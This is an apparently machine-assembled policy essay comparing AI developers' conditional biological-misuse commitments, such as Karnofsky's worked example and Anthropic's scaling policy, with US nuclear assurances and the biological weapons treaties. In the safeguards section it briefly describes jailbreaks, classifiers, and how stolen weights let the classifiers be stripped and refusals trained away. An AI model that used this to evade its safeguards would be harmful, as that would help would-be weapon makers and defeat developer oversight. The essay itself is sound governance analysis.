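# Conditional commitments by AI developers on biological misuse, and how to revise them

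## What a conditional safety commitment is

A conditional safety commitment is a promise whose content depends on a stated condition. Since 2023, several AI developers have promised that if a model becomes able to give serious help in making a biological weapon, they will put stronger protections around it and hold it back until those protections are in place. A company makes this promise before anyone knows when, or whether, a model will reach that point. Governments made conditional commitments long before AI developers did. In 2010, for instance, the United States pledged not to use nuclear weapons against certain states that had none, but reserved the right to adjust the pledge if the biological threat grew.

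For AI, the idea took shape at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and what would make it stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind by the middle of 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies use different names for these policies. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic in January 2025, uses the plainer term "if-then commitments" in *If-Then Commitments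 for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

### The five parts of a commitment

A conditional safety commitment can be divided into five parts. The trigger is the condition, such as a model reaching a described level of ability (a capability threshold, which some authors call a "tripwire"). The required action is what the developer must do, or stop doing, once the trigger occurs. The judge decides whether the trigger has occurred. Under the company frameworks, the judge is mostly the company, with outside testers in a supporting role. The reservation is a stated right to suspend or change the commitment in named circumstances. The procedure for change sets out who may rewrite the text, how much notice they must give, and what they must explain.

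METR's 2023 list also has five items, but it divides the subject differently: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. "Limits" is the trigger, "protections" and "response" make up the required action, and "evaluation" is the judge's work. "Accountability" covers both outside scrutiny of the judge and the requirement that changes to the policy not be rushed or opaque. The reservation is not on METR's list, although METR discussed it at length elsewhere on the same page. It should be on the list, because even a promise with a strict trigger and a demanding required action binds its maker very little if the maker can suspend it at will.

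METR's comparison of the twelve company frameworks suggests which parts developers find easy to write down. All twelve contain provisions for updating the text. Nine set capability thresholds, nine name conditions for halting a planned release, and eight name conditions for halting development. Provisions for updating are reasonable in themselves, since the science of testing models is young and a text from 2023 was bound to become outdated, but they are the only part of the commitment that a company can include without giving anything up.

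The trigger can be either what the developer's own model can do or how somebody else behaves. A capability condition adds duties when the model reaches a threshold, as in "If our model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, we will not release it until users cannot get that guidance from it." A compliance condition depends on another party's conduct, as in "We will keep this safeguard as long as rival developers keep comparable ones." A compliance condition in a company's framework is a competitor clause, and it usually serves as a reservation because it removes the developer's duties if a rival fails to comply.

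The two also differ in how well they can be judged. A developer can test its own model at length, but not a competitor's. As Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), companies find it very hard to know what protections their rivals have, or even how capable the rivals' unreleased models are. METR's model clause of 2023 was meant to make up for this by making the exception embarrassing to invoke. A developer could carry on despite inadequate protections if it believed that other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

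### Karnofsky's example, step by step

Karnofsky's 2024 paper works through a single commitment in detail. He wrote it as an illustration, without the commercial and legal considerations that shape a company's own documents. It remains the clearest example of a conditional commitment.

He begins by explaining that few people have the expertise to produce a given biological or chemical weapon, and fewer still would also want to use one. Much of the world's safety depends on that second group being small. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions as they came up and diagnosing what had gone wrong, would give that expertise to anyone with access to the model.

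The trigger is therefore a model's ability to advise a malicious person, interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his footnotes, Karnofsky roughly defines the person as someone with a college education, no deep relevant experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. He defines a "substantial" chance as one above 10 percent. He leaves "catastrophically damaging" undefined but offers the Covid-19 pandemic as a point of reference.

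Once a model has this ability, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The developer may also store the model only where a terrorist or terrorist organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that define it.

Under Karnofsky's wording, a developer that cannot yet meet both duties should neither deploy the model nor even keep it. A company that tests a model only after training it could therefore find that it already has a model it promised not to have. Karnofsky concludes that the developer would probably have to pause further development as soon as warning signs appeared.

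The safety buffer is needed because nobody can test directly for the ability in question. A direct test would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. Developers instead use easier substitutes, such as biology exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks of comparable difficulty. A model that does badly on these almost certainly lacks the ability, but one that does well may or may not have it. The duties should therefore begin when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

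Anthropic's 2023 policy shows one way to size such a buffer. The company committed to testing at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It aimed to set its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold of concern. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would be tested again after at most another fourfold increase, while still below the threshold. This calculation assumes that dangerous ability grows fairly smoothly with compute and that the tests trigger where their designers intended.

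A few months later, Karnofsky (2024) proposed in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that every threshold come with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could actually run. For his example, this might test whether the model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Passing would not prove that the model was dangerous in the real world, but no practical test would remain to settle the question, so the developer should act as though the model had the ability.

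Karnofsky regarded self-assessment by developers as temporary. He sketched a timetable in which formal standards and third-party audits would become more important after one or two years, and governments could then turn the commitments that had proved workable into regulation.

His estimate of what models could do dates from 2024, when he thought that even the best models probably lacked the ability in his example. Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Nine months later, announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.

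### What the safeguards consist of

A developer's duty to keep users from eliciting dangerous advice begins with training the language model to refuse harmful requests. Users try to get around these refusals with jailbreaks, which are phrasings or patterns of dialogue that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In 2024, Karnofsky wrote that jailbreaks still worked for nearly any task. Developers can easily make a model refuse more often, but it will then refuse students and doctors too.

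Many developers have therefore added classifiers, separate models that check the user's requests and the main model's answers and block those in a forbidden category. A classifier can apply strict limits to one narrow subject without affecting others. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in his own name, believes the company would not have reached its level of resistance to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons without its published commitment. He also describes the ongoing burdens: classifiers sometimes block legitimate work, customers complain or ask for exemptions, and the company has to make sure that partners who serve its models run the same filters.

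Managed access handles those exemptions by restricting a model, or one of its more sensitive capabilities, to users the developer has vetted. A vaccine researcher may have good reason to ask for information that should not be given to a stranger, so someone has to check who the researcher is.

All of this depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines without the classifiers, and can retrain it until it stops refusing, so Karnofsky's example needs its duty about theft as well as its duty about users. The security needed depends on who might try to steal the weights. His example asks for protection against terrorists, but Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls protection against the best-resourced states "currently not possible".

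Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can then study, adapt and build on a model without the developer's permission, and no one can recall the weights. A developer that took Karnofsky's commitment literally could never publish the weights of a model above the threshold. He saw the case for such a rule but did not quite endorse it. He thought some risks might be serious enough to justify guarding a company's private model but not to justify giving up the benefits of an open one. Whether to publish the weights depends partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a given model adds to what other available models already pose.

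### Language models and biological design tools

Karnofsky's example concerns a language model, which learns mostly from text and is the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as gene and protein sequences, and predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) explains why the two create different dangers.

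A language model collects knowledge scattered across the literature, explains it at the reader's level and helps when an experiment fails. People who lack expertise gain the most from this, while a leading specialist learns little, so the main effect is to increase the number of people capable of causing harm. A novice gets little out of a design tool, because using one well takes laboratory skill, computing skill and a sound idea of what to aim for. But it may allow an expert to make something that no expert could make before, which Sandbrink calls raising the ceiling of harm.

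The least certain step in the argument about language models concerns tacit knowledge, which scientists learn at the bench and written protocols leave out. Sandbrink thought that tailored instructions and troubleshooting might replace some of it, but left open whether they could replace enough for someone with little laboratory experience to succeed, which experiments would have to test. The two kinds of model may also be combined in practice, because a language model can serve as a plain-English interface to a design tool. More people could then use the design tool's more advanced capabilities.

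The distinction matters when drafting a commitment because the same required action will not suit both. A handful of rich companies train the most capable language models, and most of them control access to what they build. When Sandbrink surveyed design tools, they came from many university groups as well as companies, and their makers had released most of them openly. The likely misusers differ too. Access controls work fairly well against an opportunistic amateur, but an accomplished scientist may already have a legitimate reason to use the tool, or the skill to get round the controls. Sandbrink put more faith in intelligence work, law enforcement and stronger norms against biological weapons to stop such people. He still wanted developers to explore managed access for the riskiest design tools, and suggested a publicly maintained platform for it because many laboratories could not afford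 to run their own system.

Karnofsky's second paper similarly distinguishes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first is the adviser to novices. The second, where Karnofsky mentions design tools, is a model that could lift several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts as of 2023. This second threshold would require stronger safeguards, able to withstand state-backed jailbreaks and theft attempts. Several company frameworks, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, have a lower threshold for help to people with basic training and a higher one for help to experts or states. Design tools get far less attention, though G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, does name them in its framework and acknowledges that there is less research to go on.

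### The case for promising in advance

Karnofsky's main argument for conditional commitments is that people who disagree about the future can agree on them without first settling that disagreement. Someone who expects dangerous models within a year will expect the commitment to bring strong safeguards by then, while someone who thinks such models are decades away, or will never come, will expect it to require little more than some testing. METR had made the same argument in 2023 to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry.

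METR attached a proviso, in brackets, that the evaluations be accurate enough. I would not treat that as a detail.

The compromise between the two camps holds only while both trust the same tests. If a result is ambiguous, they return to their old disagreement by arguing over how to interpret it. Anthropic's account of its biology tests in 2026 describes a situation much like this.

Karnofsky also argued that thresholds help companies prepare, since strong security and reliable classifiers take a long time to build. With a threshold, a company knows what it must have ready and roughly by when, and test designers have something definite to look for. Governments can also see which commitments prove workable before writing any into law. His second paper limits conditional commitments to dangers whose safeguards are burdensome or slow to develop. If a safeguard is easy to adopt, a developer should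 do so as soon as the risk looks plausible, without waiting for a threshold to be crossed.

Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary commitments had limits. They would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and dangerous abilities would become cheaper to produce, which would bring in developers who had promised nothing. No test could rule out that a model had a given ability, so people who thought the danger was imminent might never find the buffer wide enough. He accepted that early commitments could contain an "escape clause" for cases where a developer outside the system was close to building a more capable model, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones.

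By 2026 Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, had lost confidence in part of the design. He now considers it a mistake to have imagined a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to convince everyone else. He expects developers to spend a long time in a wide grey zone where they can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. He also reports heavy pressure inside the company to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, because the opposite finding would have triggered very burdensome duties. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but his account is still an insider's evidence that a company is poorly placed to judge whether its own trigger has been met, and more so when the required action is more burdensome.

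A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that this position does not fit the 2024 paper. The objection is partly fair. The paper allowed for escape clauses and warned that voluntary promises would not be enough. But in its worked example, a developer that cannot meet the two duties must neither deploy nor store the model, and the escape clause appears only much later, among the limitations. A reader could easily take the example for an unconditional duty to stop. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic's own policy gave many people a similar impression, and he holds the company responsible for that. A developer that wants to keep an exception would do better to write it next to the duty it qualifies.

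## The American nuclear assurance and its reservation about biological weapons

A negative security assurance is a promise by a nuclear-armed state not to use nuclear weapons against certain states that have none. A positive assurance is a promise to help such a state if anyone attacks or threatens it with nuclear weapons. Both developed around the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised five nuclear powers and required every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. Countries that gave up these weapons wanted some protection from those that kept them. The American promise of 2010, with its reservation about biological weapons, is the closest parallel in arms control to an AI developer's commitment that changes with the biological risk.

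### From Resolution 255 to Resolution 984

The UN Security Council first responded with Resolution 255 of June 1968, which offered only a positive assurance, meaning one of help if attacked. The Council recognised that a nuclear attack on a state without nuclear weapons would require immediate action, above all by its nuclear-armed permanent members. It welcomed the intention of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to help the victim. None of the three promised not to use nuclear weapons against such states, and each could veto any help the Council proposed.

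The United States made the negative promise ten years later, in 1978, when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told a UN session on disarmament that his country would not use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state that had joined the treaty or made a comparable binding commitment. The one exception was a state that attacked the United States, its forces or its allies while allied to a nuclear power or associated with one in the attack, according to the text in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2011), the record of an April 2010 hearing. *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus* (Collina, 2010) notes that most people took this to mean the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact partners.

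In April 1995 the treaty's members were about to decide whether to extend it, which gave the nuclear powers a reason to offer reassurance. Secretary of State Warren Christopher repeated the American promise with much the same exception. The other four nuclear powers made their own statements, and the Security Council took note of all five in Resolution 984. The exception had a fairly clear trigger, because an invasion is easy to recognize and everyone knew who belonged to which alliance. The exception did not mention chemical or biological weapons.

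### Calculated ambiguity in the 1990s

Less than a year later, Defense Secretary William Perry told the Senate that an enemy who used chemical weapons against the United States would meet an "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating" response, but he declined to say what it would be. His successor, William Cohen, defended the uncertainty in 1998, saying it contributed to American security. James Baker, secretary of state during the 1991 Gulf War, had coined the term "calculated ambiguity" for this policy. Its defenders pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons and was destroying its chemical ones, so it could no longer retaliate in kind. In their view, that left nuclear weapons as the only strong deterrent.

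The Clinton administration reconciled this with its 1995 promise through the doctrine of belligerent reprisal, under which a state may answer an enemy's unlawful attack with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. *The Obama Nuclear Review* (Ford 2010) explains that officials applied the doctrine even to binding treaty protocols on nuclear-weapon-free zones, reasoning that those obligations would lapse after a chemical or biological attack. Christopher Ford, who had been the second-ranking official in the State Department bureau that judges other countries' compliance, inferred that a mere declaration deserved even less trust.

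Supporters of ambiguity relied heavily on the Gulf War, in which Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but did not use them. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) examines that record. President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled out a nuclear response even to a chemical or biological attack, but he was vague in public. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately given Iraq's foreign minister the impression that such an attack could bring tactical nuclear retaliation. After the war, Iraq's former head of military intelligence said that fear of nuclear weapons had stopped Saddam Hussein from using chemical or biological ones.

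Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, had several reasons for doubting this testimony. Iraq gained sympathy abroad by saying it was the target of nuclear threats, and the regime looked better at home saying it had acted to spare the population a nuclear attack than saying it had feared for its own survival. The Americans had also threatened to remove the regime, in much plainer words than they used about nuclear weapons. Bush's letter of January 1991 warned Iraq against chemical or biological attack, terrorism, and destroying Kuwait's oil installations, and Iraq went on to do the last two. Sagan concluded that nobody knows what effect the nuclear hints had, which seems right.

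### The commitment trap

Sagan's larger argument concerned how such threats affect the government that makes them. In his account, deterrence works when the harm from the punishment, multiplied by its probability, exceeds what the attacker hopes to gain. Five things determine how probable the punishment looks: the interests at stake, the likely damage from a counter-strike, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the leader's reputation if a threat turns out to be empty. A president's threat changes only the last of these, because an adversary can estimate the first four in advance and has no reason to revise them when the threat is made.

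A nuclear threat therefore deters by making the president less free to hold back. If the enemy attacks anyway, the president may feel compelled to use nuclear weapons when he otherwise would not have. Sagan called this the commitment trap, and he thought that ambiguous threats could create it too. The Gulf War memoirs had made the problem worse by revealing that Bush had been bluffing, so a later president would have to make a more explicit threat to get the same effect.

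Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Sagan used the Cuban missile crisis to illustrate the mechanism. In September 1962, President Kennedy warned in fairly general terms against Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles were discovered there in October, he told his advisers that he should have said the United States did not care, but that having said otherwise, he could not do nothing. The example shows that a vague warning can oblige a leader to act. It is weaker evidence that the leader must take the most drastic action available, since Kennedy chose a naval quarantine over an air attack for which his staff had already drafted a speech.

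The argument also overlooks that a threat can make nuclear use either more or less likely, depending on how well it deters. The chance of nuclear use is the chance of a biological attack multiplied by the chance of a nuclear reply, and a threat lowers the first while raising the second. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a threat these chances are 10 percent and 5 percent, so the chance of nuclear use is 0.5 percent. A threat that changes them to 4 percent and 30 percent raises the chance of nuclear use to 1.2 percent. If the same threat had cut the chance of attack to 1 percent, the chance of nuclear use would have fallen to 0.3 percent. Sagan acknowledged that nobody can measure how much such threats deter a particular adversary. He also thought that they create new dangers, because a frightened enemy might ready its chemical or biological weapons and then release them by accident,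 without authorization or after a false alarm.

Those Sagan called deterrence hawks replied that the threats work and do little harm, since countries build nuclear weapons in response to their neighbours and pay no attention to American doctrine. Sagan thought it inconsistent to treat the same doctrine as decisive in Baghdad during a crisis and irrelevant everywhere else. Arms-control advocates, whom he called nonproliferation doves, objected that no president would ever answer a biological attack with a nuclear strike. If they were right, the threat would neither deter attackers nor trap a president into carrying it out. Susan Martin disputed Sagan's article in the same journal, in an exchange published as Martin and Sagan (2001), *Correspondence*. In his reply, Sagan restated the problem as a trade-off that policymakers had not debated, which was whether better deterrence of biological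 attack was worth a greater likelihood of nuclear war when deterrence failed.

He answered that it was not, and that the United States should instead promise prompt and devastating retaliation with conventional weapons. Ten years later, the Obama administration adopted a very similar policy toward most countries.

### The 2010 review, clause by clause

The *Nuclear Posture Review*, a report on what American nuclear weapons are for and how many the country needs, came out in April 2010, about four months late. Diehl, in *U.S. Nuclear Posture Reviews*, attributes the delay to arguments within the government. Some officials wanted nuclear weapons to deter only nuclear-armed states, while others wanted to keep them as an option against chemical and biological attack. The wording on biological weapons seems to be a compromise between these positions.

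The United States promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complies with its nuclear non-proliferation obligations. The United States dropped an older exception for attacks made alongside a nuclear power, because the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, and added the compliance condition in its place.

It is much easier to establish whether a state has joined the treaty than whether it is complying with its obligations. Ford pointed out that the wording was not limited to treaty obligations, so it might also cover inspection agreements, Security Council resolutions and rules on nuclear exports. On a strict reading, the 22 treaty members that had not yet brought a required inspection agreement into force might have lost their protection over a procedural lapse.

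The administration meant something narrower. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the vast majority of countries met the condition, and he named North Korea and Iran as states that did not. In the review, the administration also stated explicitly that the United States was no more willing than before to use nuclear weapons against countries outside the promise, as Kimball and Thielmann (2010) point out in *Obama's NPR*. Still, a state near the line could not tell from the text which side it was on.

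An eligible state that used chemical or biological weapons against the United States, its allies or its partners would face "a devastating conventional military response". The United States would also hold that state's leaders and commanders personally responsible. This clause departs most from the policy of the 1990s. Defense Secretary Robert Gates explained that officials had looked for a plausible chemical attack bad enough to justify nuclear retaliation and had not found one. The next clause deals with biological weapons alone, evidently because officials could not rule out a biological attack that severe.

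In its reservation about biological weapons, the US government cited their catastrophic potential and the rapid pace of biotechnology, and reserved the right to make any adjustment in the assurance "that may be warranted". Whether an adjustment was warranted would depend on how the biological threat evolved and spread and on what the United States could do to counter it. The wording leaves unclear how these two factors combine, so a reader could suppose that a sharp rise in the threat would be enough by itself.

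When the review came out, Miller gave reporters a narrower version of the reservation. He said the government would consider an adjustment if the biological threat grew significantly and American ability to cope with it did not grow correspondingly. On this reading, the promise stands as long as vaccines, detection and treatment improve as fast as the means of attack. If they fall behind, the government can spend money on closing the gap instead of changing its promise. But the review did not include this second condition, and Miller went back to the review's wording in his written testimony to the Senate two weeks later.

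The clause also lacks most of what anyone else would need to judge its use. It contains no measure of the threat or of the capacity to meet it, such as a number of states with biological programmes, a category of pathogen, or a standard for how quickly the country should be able to produce a vaccine. Karnofsky's worked example, by contrast, puts rough figures on its trigger. The clause doesn't limit the possible adjustments either, so a president might withdraw the promise only from states with biological weapons, or from everyone.

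The drafters also did not specify who would decide whether a state was in compliance. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) noticed the omission and assumed that each government would judge for itself, as American policy had long held. Miller confirmed to the senators that the United States would make the determination. Ford found this odd because some American findings on compliance rest on secret intelligence and are themselves secret. A country could therefore lose its protection without being able to find out, and would then have no reason to change its behaviour to regain it.

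The biological reservation also does not require the United States to give notice, consult the states that rely on the assurance, or publish its reasons. The review was a statement of policy, so, as Ford observed, the president could alter the assurance whether or not he had reserved the right to. He could also do so without telling anybody.

### Whether the reservation weakened the promise

Daryl Kimball and Greg Thielmann, both of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the review as a whole but thought the reservation was a mistake. They argued that it signalled a future retreat from the goal of using nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack. They also feared that it would encourage governments that hoped to gain political power from a biological programme, because it treated biological weapons as if they could be as destructive as nuclear ones. A state that wants the United States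 to take it seriously could conclude from the clause that biological weapons would have that effect.

Miller thought the incentives worked in the opposite direction. The promise was meant to draw states away from nuclear weapons, and the reservation was meant to keep them from turning to biological ones instead. Both effects are possible, and neither side had evidence about how any government had read the clause.

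Critics on the right thought the administration had already promised too much. Senator John McCain, the committee's senior Republican, complained that it had overturned a bipartisan policy of ambiguity that had kept aggressors cautious. Senator Lamar Alexander told a reporter that he also preferred ambiguity. An unqualified promise would have included no concession to these critics, and a later administration could easily have dropped it.

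The best argument for the reservation is the history of the 1995 assurance, which had no exception for biological or chemical attack. Within a year, American officials were behaving as though it did. By 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal, every nuclear power except China had backed away from its 1995 pledge. Ford doubted that a government facing catastrophic defeat would keep any such promise, and noted that many observers disbelieve even China's long-standing pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Other states were always likely to suspect an unstated exception for a biological attack that killed vast numbers of people. By stating the exception, the United States narrowed its promise slightly on paper but made the rest more believable.

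This defence works only up to a point. Announcing a reservation is more honest than concealing it, and this one was also fairly narrow, since it would not have covered a president who withdrew the promise because of a cyberattack. But a reservation limits a government only if others can tell when its condition has not been met. Without a measure of the biological threat, a president could have cited the reservation on almost any day after April 2010, and no one could have shown that he was wrong.

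Sagan's argument applies only weakly to the clause. The government said that it might one day revise its promise not to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, which is not a threat to use them. It had also pledged a conventional response, so a president would break the government's word by doing nothing after such an attack, but not by using only conventional weapons. For states covered by the assurance, the reputational pressure that Sagan feared would therefore mostly push a president towards conventional war.

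### The later reviews and the British version

The Trump administration's 2018 review kept the promise and the compliance condition word for word. But it widened the reservation from biological weapons to "non-nuclear strategic attack technologies" in general, a category that could include cyberattacks on power grids or on the command systems of nuclear forces. As in 2010, the United States could adjust the assurance as the technologies covered evolved and spread and as its ability to counter them changed. The administration did not have to show that the biological threat had grown before widening the reservation, because the original clause did not restrict changes to itself.

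In 2022 the Biden administration restated the promise with the same two eligibility conditions but without the reservation. For all other states, it kept a narrow range of circumstances in which nuclear weapons might deter non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. Calculated ambiguity therefore continued for the countries the United States was most likely to fight, and Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, still called for an end to it. He also urged the United States to reject threats of belligerent reprisal against civilians.

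No president publicly invoked the biological reservation in the twelve years between its appearance and its omission, but this is weak evidence about whether its condition was ever met. In the early 2020s, the State Department accused two countries, Russia and North Korea, of running offensive biological weapons programmes, and the assurance covered neither. Russia is a nuclear power, and North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. For the states the assurance did cover, the government had not set a level of threat that would trigger the reservation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it judged the threat tolerable or never assessed it.

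Britain adopted a similar clause in its defence review of October 2010. It withheld its assurance from states in "material breach" of their non-proliferation obligations, a higher threshold than the American one, since a minor lapse would not ordinarily count. It also reserved the right to review the promise if the future threat from chemical or biological weapons made this necessary. The clause mentioned only the threat, not the country's capacity to counter it, so better defences alone would not keep the promise in place. In 2021 the government extended the reservation to emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact. Like the United States, Britain added reasons for revising the promise without specifying how it would decide on a revision.

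### The Budapest Memorandum

A promise with weak remedies can fail even when its wording is clear. When the Soviet Union broke up, a large part of its nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In connection with that decision, Russia, the United States and Britain gave it assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. They repeated the negative assurance of the time and pledged to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The parties would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

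Russia seized Crimea in 2014. President Vladimir Putin suggested that if a revolution had taken place in Kyiv, Ukraine was now a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia thus decided for itself that its promise had lapsed. Ukraine asked for the consultations, and Russia did not take part. When Russia launched a much larger invasion in February 2022, it vetoed the Security Council resolution condemning the attack. The United States and Britain chose to send weapons and impose sanctions, but in 1994 they had promised only to consult in response to a conventional invasion.

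## The Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention

When states banned biological warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, many of them stated in advance what behaviour by other states would release them from the promise. Russia, by contrast, suggested only after seizing Crimea that its promise to Ukraine no longer applied. The Protocol is still in force and had 146 members in April 2025. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, governments made a broader promise without such conditions. The United States had already done the same on its own in 1969.

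### How a ban became a promise not to strike first

The Protocol came out of a conference on the arms trade. The United States wanted to stop exports of poison gas, but countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them vulnerable to countries that had one. As Zanders (2025) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the delegates eventually banned the use of gas in war instead of restricting its trade. Poland's General Sosnkowski insisted that they add bacteriological weapons. He argued that germs were easier and cheaper to make than gas, that a country could produce them in complete secrecy, and that nobody could confine them to a chosen area once released. The American delegate had no instructions on this and accepted the addition immediately.

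The Protocol's members agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical and biological disarmament, infers from this phrase that the Protocol works like a contract, so a member that is attacked with biological weapons by another member may respond with its own. He also infers that members may use these weapons against outsiders, such as a state that has not joined or an insurgent group. The Protocol also did not bind states that had signed but not ratified it. Japan, which did not ratify it until 1970, spread plague and other diseases in China during the 1930s and 1940s.

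Many governments made the right to retaliate explicit in a reservation when they joined the Protocol. In the typical wording that Zanders quotes, they "shall cease to be bound by the Protocol" towards any state that violates it, or whose allies do. The state invoking this compliance condition decides whether the enemy has met it. Because the condition also covers allies, a country that had complied could still lose its protection if an ally used biological weapons.

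According to *Geneva Protocol*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the reservations and the contractual form together reduced the ban to a no-first-use agreement. A state could retaliate in kind only if it had the weapons, and the Protocol did not restrict developing, producing or stockpiling them. During the Second World War, Britain, which had made such a reservation, prepared some five million cattle cakes containing anthrax in case Germany used biological weapons first. Other states cannot easily distinguish a stockpile kept for retaliation from one kept for a first strike, so each state's stockpile gave others a reason to build their own.

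### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It would not use them even in retaliation, would destroy its stocks, and would limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He made neither decision conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. The United States was not yet a party to the Geneva Protocol because the Senate had not approved it.

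In public, Nixon emphasised that biological weapons had unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable effects and might start global epidemics. Inside the government, officials also doubted that the weapons were useful on the battlefield, because germs take days to make anyone ill and their spread depends on the weather. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a catastrophic attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that American research was also making it easier for other countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States had the strongest conventional and nuclear forces, so it had much to lose if such weapons spread. Nixon also had a political motive, since critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. He overruled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep some offensive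 capacity.

Almost none of this reasoning depended on Soviet behaviour. If the Soviet Union had secretly kept its biological weapons, the American ones would still have been slow and hard to control, and research on them would still have helped other countries. Any promise of this kind therefore needs no compliance condition if keeping it is worthwhile even when others cheat.

To apply the test properly, a government has to consider whether a compliance condition would save it from fighting at a disadvantage after the other side cheats, and whether the prospect of retaliation would discourage the other side from cheating at all. American officials saw little battlefield disadvantage in giving up biological weapons, and they had nuclear weapons as a substitute deterrent. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled asking whether the country should keep a few biological weapons as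 a deterrent. Nixon answered that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally partly because he could still threaten to use nuclear weapons, a more destructive threat that his successors later tried to limit through the nuclear assurance. A state with a hostile neighbour and no nuclear weapons might have applied the test honestly and decided against renouncing biological weapons.

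Nixon treated chemical weapons differently in the same announcement, promising only not to use them first. Soldiers facing gas must fight in masks and heavy suits, and if only one side can use gas, only the other side has this handicap. The ability to retaliate with gas therefore had a military value that biological weapons lacked. The United States kept the distinction when it ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1975. Its reservation applies only to chemical weapons, according to a list published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The test explains why the same government made one promise conditional and the other unconditional under a single treaty.

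The military part of the 1969 case would weaken if someone developed a biological weapon that its owner could aim and control, but Meselson's argument about helping other countries would remain.

### The Convention and the Soviet programme

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and the American decision made such a treaty much easier to negotiate. The Convention opened for signature in April 1972, came into force in March 1975 and now has 189 members. They promise never, in any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Peaceful purposes include protective work, so a member may keep small amounts of a dangerous germ to test a vaccine. Zanders points out that each member takes on this obligation separately, and a violation by one does not release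 the others.

A state may withdraw from the Biological Weapons Convention if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It judges this for itself, but it must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The United States' 2010 reservation has no such requirement.

The Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members can veto any action. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, and Western governments that saw little use for biological weapons thought an unverified ban was an acceptable risk.

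The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention despite being one of the three governments that held its official copies. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked alongside military laboratories. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the authorities blamed contaminated meat.

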